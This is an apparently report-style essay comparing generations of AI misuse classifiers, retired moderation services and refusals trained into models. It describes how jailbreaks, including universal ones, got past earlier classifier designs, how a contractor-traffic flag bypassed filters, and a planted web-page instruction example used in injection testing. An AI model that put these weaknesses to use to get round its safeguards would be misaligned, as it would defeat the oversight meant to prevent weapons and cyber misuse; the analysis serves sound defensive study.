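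## How Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers changed between generations

The best-documented replacement of safeguards in a deployed AI system involves the classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers have described four designs since early 2025 and measured each one's computing overhead, refusals and resistance to attack. They dropped one part after testing what it contributed, and another without publishing such a test.

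The classifiers mainly target jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, are the greatest concern. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explains that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once is much less useful than a universal one.

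### Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, introduced the first generation. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemical weapons. The researchers used the rules to generate artificial training examples for the classifiers, so they could respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples.

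An input classifier read the user's prompt, and an output classifier read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway. The output classifier handled many common jailbreaks by itself. The researchers chose the input classifier to catch attempts to get around the output classifier, much as Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing a control for what the other is likely to miss.

According to Anthropic, the pair of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. When the company offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

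### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the three later designs. The researchers first attacked the pair of classifiers again and found two kinds of weakness, both because each classifier saw only half of the conversation. A prompt could look harmless until Claude began to answer it, and an answer could look harmless without the prompt.

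Attacks of this kind tend to make the model less capable. On a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% under one attack and 49% under another. This difference concerned the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces capability even less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone. As Claude writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context of everything before it, and can stop the answer at any point.

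Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges without special training, so they used it for that and dropped the output classifier. Anthropic describes this as replacing the input and output classifiers with a single one. The new arrangement took about 50% more compute to run because the output classifier had been a smaller model.

They also say they could have kept the output classifier running alongside the exchange classifier for defence in depth, but chose the simpler design. They report no test of the combination, so their results don't show how many of the harmful answers missed by the exchange classifier would have been caught by the output classifier. There may have been few, since the exchange classifier received everything the output classifier did. But the output classifier was built on a different model, so it might still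 have caught some.

Keeping the output classifier alongside the exchange classifier would have used more computation. If the original pair used 100 units, the exchange classifier used 150, and the output classifier alone must have used less than 100, so the combination would have used between 150 and 250. For a team that already thought the safeguards used a lot of computation, this was a reasonable argument for leaving the output classifier out, but it doesn't show that the classifier had become redundant.

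### A smaller model in front

The researchers then built a cascade to reduce compute. A small classifier screened every exchange and sent those it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. Because the small classifier never refused anything itself, the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their internal tests.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from the cascade arrangement. The researchers had also switched to a newer base model and made the software more efficient. Those changes alone would have cut compute to a third, even if the larger classifier had continued to read everything. Putting the small model in front reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

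The small classifier now used about 77% of the computation because it had to read all the traffic. That made it the obvious part to replace next.

### A probe in place of the small model

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, although Claude has already done so in order to answer. A probe avoids the repetition by reading the activations that Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

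z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations for one token from all layers of the network, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score z is called a logit. A score of zero means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

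Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is harder because each training example has only one label, which applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm during the opening towards 50%, since half the examples that begin that way are labelled "harmful". The researchers therefore weighted each position in the text in proportion to the exponential of its score. A position with a score of +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe receives almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

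Anthropic also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting, or limiting the probe to fewer layers of the network each made it easier to beat.

The researchers compared the probe with the cascade's two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract dangerous information. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small classifier and almost as few as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The attacks were recordings, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

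### Why the probe did not replace both classifiers

The probe performed well and used little compute, so Anthropic could have retired the large classifier too. Instead, the researchers tested averaging the scores of two detectors. Combining the small and large classifiers helped a little. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked much better than using either alone.

They attribute this to less correlated predictions. For each pair of detectors, they compared how the two ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The large classifier's ranking differed more from the probe's than from the small classifier's. The researchers trained the probe on the same kind of examples as the classifiers and took its training labels from another classifier, so the difference probably comes from what the probe reads. Yang's rule layer seems to have complemented his AI judges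 for a similar reason.

This comparison also makes the case for retiring the small classifier stronger than the case for retiring the output classifier. The researchers measured how much the small classifier and the probe each added to the large classifier, and kept the probe because it added more. They chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which inflates the scores of all the combinations. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the large classifier, so the choice of weights probably didn't decide the result.

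In the final design, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike the simple rule, under which any layer can block a request, this rule lets either detector override the other if it is confident enough. Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above zero, and the probe gives an exchange +3. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is +0.3 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier is more confident that the exchange is harmless and gives it −5, the final score is −0.6 and the answer continues.

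Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 to the classifier, which would not process the other 945,000. The system would refuse about 500, so the combined score would clear about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

The probe is now difficult to remove because it controls what the classifier receives and contributes more than half of the final score. Anyone who switched it off to measure its contribution would first have to decide what to do with the probe's inputs, as in BARBICAN.

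### Comparing the four designs

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system with eight questions about dangerous weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute column below shows compute use relative to the original pair, which is set at 100.

| Design | Compute | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
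|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply because the large classifier reads less traffic and the probe adds almost nothing. In the cascade, the large classifier read 10% of the traffic and accounted for about 23% of the total cost of 27.8 units, or 6.4 units. Reading 5.5% of the traffic should cost about 3.5 units, which is the figure in the table and leaves almost nothing for the probe. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% it reported for the first generation.

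The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker because testers found so few. If the exchange classifier were no better than the original pair, and every query had the same small chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still happen about a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the final design. Together, the three later designs had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. A difference at least that large in the same direction would happen by chance only 4% or 5% of the time, so judging both sides of the conversation together seems to help. The three later designs had one, two and five jailbreaks, so their ranking could easily be luck.

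Queries aren't really independent, since one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The conditions also changed between rows:

| Design | Model guarded | Classifiers built from | Rules for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model | Original |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Original |
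| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | An internal model and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A probe on Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised |

Under the revised rules, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for jailbreaks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the later designs did well under harder conditions. Cunningham and colleagues believe that changing the guarded model between the first two rows made little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

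Testers found four universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that got answers to all eight questions, against the original pair of classifiers. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the other two designs. But experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A round of paid testing that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

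The change in refusals depends heavily on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the first generation's original 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the researchers' newer version of the input and output pair, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. Compared with the cascade, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, or about 140 more per million requests, possibly in part because the probe tends to flag harmless science questions. Anthropic accepted the increase in exchange for a system that cost an eighth as much to run and did at least as well against testers.

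### What ran in production

The published descriptions of how the final design was measured are hard to reconcile. Cunningham and colleagues write that they measured it in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally evaluates real traffic without acting on the results. Anthropic's announcement gives the same refusal rate but describes "one month of deployment" on the same model's traffic. According to an appendix to the paper, the refusal rates of all four systems come from the first week after deployment.

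Whether the new system was live or in shadow deployment in December matters little for the refusal rate, because a system flags much the same requests either way. It matters more for the older classifiers, because a live system may already have replaced its predecessor, while a shadow deployment would only have recorded results, and another system was presumably still blocking requests. The new system was probably in shadow deployment that month, since that description is more specific and gives exact dates.

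Anthropic writes in its February 2026 risk report that it has changed the classifiers repeatedly, to make them more robust and to cut costs. Before a significant change, it generally offers rewards for breaking the new system. The report says the safeguards are based on Constitutional Classifiers, but doesn't identify which version was in use. It covers Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the system cards for both models record deployment under AI Safety Level 3. That standard sets a goal for protection that different classifiers could meet.

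Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about its updated safety policy, still refers to "input and output classifiers". That phrase could describe any of the four designs, because an exchange classifier also reads inputs and outputs. Public evidence shows that Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers in its research and probably did so in its products. It doesn't establish when, or whether the old classifiers ran alongside the new ones for a time.

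In May 2025, Anthropic described a stack with real-time classifiers and more powerful offline ones, which would look for jailbreaks after the event. Offline classifiers can be more accurate because they don't have to return results while a user waits. According to the risk report, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" the offline classifiers by February 2026 because their findings weren't actionable enough to make them a priority. Anthropic thus disclosed that it had weakened an older control, but it didn't say that it was relying on a newer layer instead.

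Some users are exempt from the real-time classifiers. According to the February report, Anthropic allows up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. It also exempts Claude Gov, a product for people with US security clearances. Anthropic had tightened the rules in November 2025 by granting exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations.

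Other traffic bypassed the classifiers by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. These conversations involved about 50,000 people giving feedback on Claude, and the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that they carried a flag marking them as internal use. The generation of classifier Anthropic had installed made no difference for this traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had already found in their own testing that software bugs can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

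### Filters on the newest models

By October 2026, Anthropic had broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 but still used its older filters on less capable models. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) writes that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. The Opus 5.5 safeguards also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. The baseline protections that Anthropic listed for Haiku 4.5 in February didn't include a real-time classifier, but Haiku 5.5 has one because Anthropic considers it capable enough to need it.

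Anthropic may also have extended the probe-first arrangement beyond weapons to other kinds of misuse. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5 as a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. That is the same structure as the final design, but the account is secondhand.

Anthropic has also changed what happens after a classifier flags a request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker. A user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can accept the extra false alarms from a stricter classifier. But the protection now depends partly on Opus 5 and its own filters. If Anthropic later retired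 Opus 5 or loosened its safeguards, it would have to check how that affected Fable 5.

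## Moderation services that were retired and what replaced them

Anthropic could replace its classifiers without announcing a date, because no outside developer ran them directly. A company that offers a safety filter to outside developers normally warns them before switching it off. These notices are the clearest public evidence that companies retire older controls.

These moderation services check text or images for content such as hate, threats and sexual material. Developers use them to screen what people post on websites, what they send to AI models and what the models write back.

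### OpenAI's text-only model

OpenAI has offered a free moderation service since 2022. A developer sends it text and gets back a score for each type of harm. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a new model for the service, omni-moderation, on September 26, 2024. The model accepts images as well as text in six categories, covering violence, self-harm and sexual content. It also adds two text-only categories, one for instructions for wrongdoing and one for instructions for wrongdoing that involves violence.

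OpenAI tested both models in 40 languages and found that the new one did better in 98% of them, presumably 39. The company doesn't name the exception, so developers who serve users in that language can't tell from the announcement whether they would gain anything by switching.

OpenAI also calibrated the new model's scores to match more closely the probability that a text breaks the relevant rule, so developers who switched had to recheck their thresholds.

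The old model, text-moderation, stayed available for 13 months after the new one arrived. OpenAI notified developers on April 28, 2025, and shut the model down on October 27, 2025, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. OpenAI gives no specific reason for this shutdown, but says in general that it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones.

OpenAI's list goes back to 2022 and includes no other moderation model. But one of the names it retired in 2025 was text-moderation-007, which suggests there were earlier versions. If so, OpenAI replaced them without listing them.

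In June 2026, the September 2024 version of omni-moderation was still current, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It still supported images in only six categories, although OpenAI had said at launch that it was working on more. The model may have remained good enough, or OpenAI may have put less work into it. The published test results date from the launch, so they can't show which explanation is right.

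### Perspective API

Perspective API has no named successor. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to score comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. AI developers also used it to remove toxic text from training data and to score their models' output for toxicity.

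Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw says it is retiring the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it wants to work on new challenges. It offers no direct help with migration and mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective without naming any.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements. The alternatives they considered all have drawbacks. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service has fixed categories, and developers who call it by its "latest" name may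 get a different model without knowing. Language models such as Llama Guard can follow a written policy, but then whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but newspapers can't use them to screen new comments. Hartmann and colleagues also asked Jigsaw to release the model itself or pass the project to a group that could maintain it. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

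Perspective had serious flaws, so some users may end up with a better replacement. For example, it scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. But it outperformed academic hate-speech classifiers in realistic tests.

Jigsaw had also replaced the model behind Perspective several years before it announced the shutdown. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts were no longer rated toxic, while about 200 were newly rated toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A website that blocked comments above a fixed score could have become much more permissive without changing anything itself.

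### Azure Content Moderator

Microsoft has retired Azure Content Moderator in stages. In *We are retiring Azure Media Analytics preview processors on June 1, 2020*, it announced the end of a preview version of its video moderation, along with four other video tools, because they used older technology and few customers relied on them. According to Palani's developer forum post, *What is Azure Content Moderator Service?*, Microsoft set December 31, 2021, as the end date for the service's tool that let people review flagged material, but kept the automated checks running.

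In February 2024, Microsoft deprecated the rest of the service, meaning it still works but customers should move off it. Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* initially gave the end date as "by February 2027", which Microsoft later changed to March 15, 2027. Visual Studio Magazine's *'Azure AI Content Safety' Service Targets Developer Online Environments* (2023) reported the release of the successor, Azure AI Content Safety, in October 2023. Customers will therefore have been able to use both services for about 41 months.

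Microsoft says it replaced the old service because the new one performs better. According to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old classifiers worked only in English and gave a yes-or-no answer for each type of content. The new ones work in many languages and rate how severe the content is.

However, Microsoft's comparison omits several features of the old service. *What is Azure Content Moderator?* lists finding personal data in text, reading words inside images, detecting faces and matching images against a customer's own list. Customers can train the new service to recognise their own categories of images, which may partly replace the image lists. They can also moderate video by adapting Microsoft's sample code.

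It is unclear whether the new service replaced the old one's built-in list of offensive terms. Microsoft's comparison states that the new service has no such list, but Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes built-in lists of profanities in the service's online studio.

A newer filter can therefore be better at its main job and still miss content that the old one caught. For example, an online marketplace might have used the old service's personal-data check to stop sellers from posting phone numbers. If it switched to the new service and tested only for hate and sexual content, it would see an improvement and might not notice that phone numbers were getting through.

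### Llama Guard and Prompt Guard

Meta publishes the weights of its safety classifiers, so developers can run them on their own computers. It released Prompt Guard in July 2024 to detect attempts to manipulate a language model. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes the classifier's two warning labels. "Jailbreak" covered explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, while "injection" covered any out-of-place instruction, such as a line on a web page asking an AI assistant to recommend one product over all others. Meta advised developers to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, but to check web pages and other outside material for both.

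Meta released a successor with its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* calls the new classifier a "drop-in replacement" for all uses and tells developers to migrate. But the new version has no injection label. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* explains that the label's aim was too broad to be useful in practice. The new version flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, so it would probably pass the line about recommending a product.

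In Meta's own tests, the new version is far better at catching explicit attacks. With both versions set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old one caught 21.2% of jailbreaks and the new one caught 97.5%. In AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents encounter planted instructions, the new version prevented 81.2% of attacks and the old one prevented 67.6%, with the same loss of usefulness. Meta didn't report how many attacks the old version caught that the new one missed.

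Llama Guard checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for two versions of Llama Guard 3, one for text and one that also handles images. Meta wanted to combine them in one classifier that would work with Llama 4. It still recommends a third, much smaller version of Llama Guard 3 for some uses, such as running on devices with little computing power.

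Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* compares the new classifier with the two that it replaces. These are the results for checking answers:

| Test material | Harm caught, old | Harm caught, new | False alarms, old | False alarms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 65% | 69% | 14% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 45% | 43% | 4% | 3% |
| Text with one image | 31% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 41% | 61% | 10% | 9% |

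In languages other than English, the new version misses slightly more harm but also raises fewer false alarms, so it may simply be less strict. Both versions miss more than half of the harmful answers in those languages, so running them together could be worthwhile if they miss different ones. However, they may miss the same ones, because Meta trained the new version partly on the old versions' data.

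### Shutting down a service and superseding a download

Developers could no longer use OpenAI's old moderation model after October 27, 2025. Meta cannot shut off copies of Prompt Guard that people have already downloaded. The licence for the original version lets Meta withdraw permission from anyone who breaks its terms, and permission also ends for anyone who sues Meta claiming that the Llama models infringe their rights. Otherwise, developers can keep running it indefinitely.

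When a hosted service closes, the effect on a developer's software depends on how that software handles failed requests. Microsoft warned users of its old video tools that their applications would start to get errors. An application that blocks content after an error may stop working, which somebody will notice quickly, but one that treats an error as "nothing found" will let everything through unchecked. The same choice accounted for most of the effect when researchers deleted a classifier from the BARBICAN gateway.

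A shutdown also sets a deadline for testing the old filter and its successor on the same cases. OpenAI's customers had 13 months to do this. Users of Perspective can compare it with any possible replacement until the end of 2026. After that, they can do so only on texts for which someone has saved Perspective's scores.

Developers who keep running an old open model avoid these problems. Nobody can change the model without their knowledge, the way Jigsaw changed Perspective. But these developers also miss the maker's later improvements.

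### What the developers who relied on them did

There seems to be no published count of how many developers moved to a successor, ran both services or went without a replacement. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, was using OpenAI's moderation service alongside its own filters in 2024, so it would have kept some protection even if it hadn't migrated. This is only one example, and it comes from OpenAI's promotion of its new model.

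Download figures from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, are weak evidence of whether developers migrated. In June 2026, more than a year after Meta told them to, the original Prompt Guard had about 898,000 downloads in the previous month, roughly six times as many as the larger version of its successor. In September, the site's figure for Meta's original was about 4.5 million.

Many systems therefore probably still fetch the old version, but the download figures don't measure how many rely on it for protection. An automated test may download the same model hundreds of times a day, while a company that saved its own copy in 2024 may never download it again. Some downloads could also come from researchers comparing the two versions.

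### What the notices can show

| Control | Overlap with successor | Successor | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-moderation | 13 months, ended October 2025 | omni-moderation | None announced |
| Perspective API | None | None named | The whole service |
| Azure Content Moderator | About 41 months, ending March 2027 | Azure AI Content Safety | Possibly checks for personal data and faces, and matching against image lists |
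| Llama Guard 3 (8B and 11B) | Since April 2025, no end date | Llama Guard 4 | None announced, but it catches slightly less harm outside English |
| Prompt Guard | Since July 2024 release was superseded in April 2025, no end date | Prompt Guard 2 | Separate label for injected instructions |

OpenAI has switched off its old model, and Jigsaw and Microsoft have set dates for shutting down theirs. These retirements are evidence against the idea that safety controls only accumulate, as they seemed to on building sites. One likely reason for them is that the company running an old service has to pay for it, while customers do most of the work of moving to a new one.

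These five cases were chosen because they are publicly documented, so they can't show how often companies retire controls or whether retirement left the systems that used them with weaker protection. The effect of a shutdown can depend on whether a developer moves to a replacement or goes without the control.

The notices also cover only products that outsiders use. OpenAI's notice shows that other developers lost access to text-moderation, but OpenAI may have stopped using it in its own products years earlier, or may still be using it. A company can replace a filter inside its own chatbot without telling anyone. Counting shutdown notices would therefore miss many replacements and nearly all displacement.

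## Whether outer filters have taken over from refusals trained into the model

Trained refusals are an obvious control for outer filters to replace. Once a company has put classifiers around a model, it could train the model to refuse less. Many users would welcome this, because such a model usually also turns away fewer harmless requests.

An outsider would need results for the same harmful prompts on each successive model, with the outer filters on and off, to tell whether filters are taking over from trained refusals. If they are, the share of prompts that get harmful answers should rise from release to release with the filters off but stay level with them on.

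Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes exactly this series, but both test the bare model, and some of their comparisons come close. Both companies revise their tests often, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards, so comparisons are fair only between models tested for the same card.

### Safe completions

OpenAI made refusals harder to count when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either help or refuse, depending on the request. With GPT-5, it began training for "safe completions", which depends on whether the answer is safe. A model asked about a dangerous process may now explain the general science but leave out the practical steps.

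OpenAI still trains Astra to refuse tasks that its policy disallows, but it now mainly measures whether Astra's answers are safe. A fall in refusals could therefore mean that Astra is giving better partial answers. Only a rise in unsafe answers would suggest that outer filters have taken over from trained refusals.

Partial answers can also go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes answers that decline the explicit request and then supply related practical detail. In one test, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's strict grading flagged many such answers, although they often discouraged drug use.

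### The bare model from one release to the next

The Astra card gives biology scores for three generations of GPT models without their outer layers. A perfect score is 1:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, answered safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use, answered safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless, not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

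GPT-5.6 looks like the most plausible case of outer filters taking over from trained refusals. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards around the model for that generation, partly by adding activation classifiers, and the model's scores without those safeguards fell on both kinds of risky request. Each fell by only 0.015, though, and OpenAI gives no margin of error. The score on harmless requests rose much more, so OpenAI may have accepted a few more unsafe answers to get far fewer needless refusals. Better classifiers would make that compromise easier to accept, though OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason.

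With Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself, and Astra scored higher than both its predecessors on risky requests. It also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models.

The full system, with safeguards running, also became stricter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models this way. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Between these two generations, OpenAI made both the model and the full system stricter, rather than shifting refusals from the model to outer filters.

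Anthropic's results are less reassuring. It ran the same prompts on each model with no system prompt, as a software developer might, and with the system prompt that it uses on Claude.ai. The production classifiers were off both times:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no system prompt | Unsafe answers, Claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
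| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the bare model's share of unsafe answers rose by about three-quarters, while the share under the Claude.ai prompt barely moved. This is what would happen if an outer layer, in this case written instructions, were taking over from trained refusals. However, Anthropic describes the decline as a weakness, not a choice. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, which Fable's special classifiers for biology and cybersecurity are not meant to cover.

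In longer conversations, the bare model also did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, where classifiers do run. Anthropic reports that the system prompt and the production safeguards reduced these problems. Developers who build on the bare model get the Claude.ai prompt's protection only if they write a similar prompt, which Anthropic encourages.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model itself seems to have taken over the job of written instructions. OpenAI put agents in realistic workplace software and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The small effect on Astra may not be a good reason to drop the policy, because So and colleagues found that written safeguards that look redundant under one model can be essential under another.

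### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos, which is for vetted people and organisations. Any difference in what users can do with the two must therefore come from the outer layers.

That difference is large in cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an old version of Firefox. Anthropic published no equivalent figure for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber capability tests. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8.

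Trained refusals did almost nothing to stop the model in the Firefox test. They weren't meant to, because security testers have legitimate reasons to write exploits and a model that refused would be useless to them. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests for coding help about as often as recent Claude models did.

Trained refusals persist in biology even where Anthropic doesn't formally count them as a protection. Its list of protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons includes classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for finding jailbreaks and security for the model's weights, but doesn't mention refusals. Yet the model refused so often during tests of dangerous capabilities that Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without harmlessness training, which also refused occasionally.

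Astra's refusals also make its abilities harder to measure. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If the adjusted score excludes refused questions, then Astra refused about 24% of the test.

### What fallback protects

Sending a flagged request to another model is called fallback. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that developers could set the original Fable 5 either to refuse flagged requests or to pass them to Opus 4.8 and notify the user of the switch. The classifiers also covered requests about building advanced AI, and Anthropic later revised that safeguard to trigger fallback too.

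When a classifier triggers a fallback to another model, protection depends partly on that model, as with Fable 5's biology requests. But if the classifier misses a harmful request, the request stays with Fable, and the only refusals left are those trained into it.

Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card before it released Claude Opus 5.5, so the card can't show how Opus 5.5 handles flagged requests. If Opus 5.5 also falls back to another model for those requests, a test of its own refusals would have to separate its answers from the other model's.

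### When approval takes the place of a filter

OpenAI tested how its Daybreak programme for vetted defenders affects cyber red-teaming (authorized mock attacks) as well as exploit writing. Astra completed 7.4% of the red-teaming tasks with ordinary safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue access. With the same access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, many of which were presumably outside the programme's scope. OpenAI doesn't break that result down by layer, so the remaining protection could come from trained refusals, filters or both.

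For the work that Daybreak unlocks, most of the protection now depends on checking who the user is and monitoring what they do. OpenAI's list of threats includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. A classifier checks each request regardless of who sends it, but an intruder can take over an account after its owner has passed an identity check. This is presumably why Daybreak has extra account security.

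Intruders' success at writing exploits depends heavily on the vetting. Suppose every intruder applies for Daybreak, 1% get in, and OpenAI's test results for exploit writing apply to them. The 99% who are rejected would complete 2.4% of their tasks and the 1% who are admitted would complete 92%, for an average of about 3.3%. If 10% got in, the average would be 11.4%, more than four times the rate under ordinary safeguards. Monitoring and bans should lower both averages.

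Anthropic planned similar arrangements for Mythos 5.1. Life scientists could already apply for looser biology safeguards, and vetted security workers were due to get looser cyber safeguards soon after the launch. Anthropic also offers the model's abilities in a narrower form through Claude Security, which uses the model to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Claude Security is open to all enterprise customers, and its limits partly take the place of vetting.

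### British tests with the classifiers off

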